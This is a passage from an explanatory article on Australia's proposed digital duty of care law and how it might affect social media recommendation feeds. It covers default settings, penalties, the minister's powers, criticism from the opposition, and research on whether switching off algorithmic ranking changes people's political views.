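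Many more people may use a setting when it is the default than when they have to turn it on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021 about hiding the number of likes on posts. When the setting was optional, 0.72 percent of people turned it on, while 35 percent kept it when it was on from the start. Australia's direct question falls between these two designs, and nobody yet knows how people will answer it. Companies have a reason to word it in favour of recommendations, since people whom Meta moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent 20 percent less time on Facebook.

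The wording may depend on rules that the communications minister has yet to make. *Digital Duty of Care*, a note on the draft by the law firm Mallesons, says providers will have to offer tools of this kind as the minister directs. GeekRadar reports that the minister can specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work, and that the wider duty takes effect after 12 months.

That wider duty could affect rankings more directly. Companies must reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm or face a maximum penalty of 5 percent of worldwide turnover or 109.2 million Australian dollars, whichever is greater. If a company learned that its recommendations were leading teenagers to posts that encourage eating disorders, it might have to change the ranking. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it. But an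 analysis of the draft by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little to suggest that the duty would cover risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the European law. If that is right, companies could probably still choose weights that reward political attacks, as critics say MSI's did.

Letting people switch ranking off may not change their political opinions much, since Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on people's views when they switched off X's ranking. Australians who choose recommendations will still get them with whatever weights the company is using at the time.
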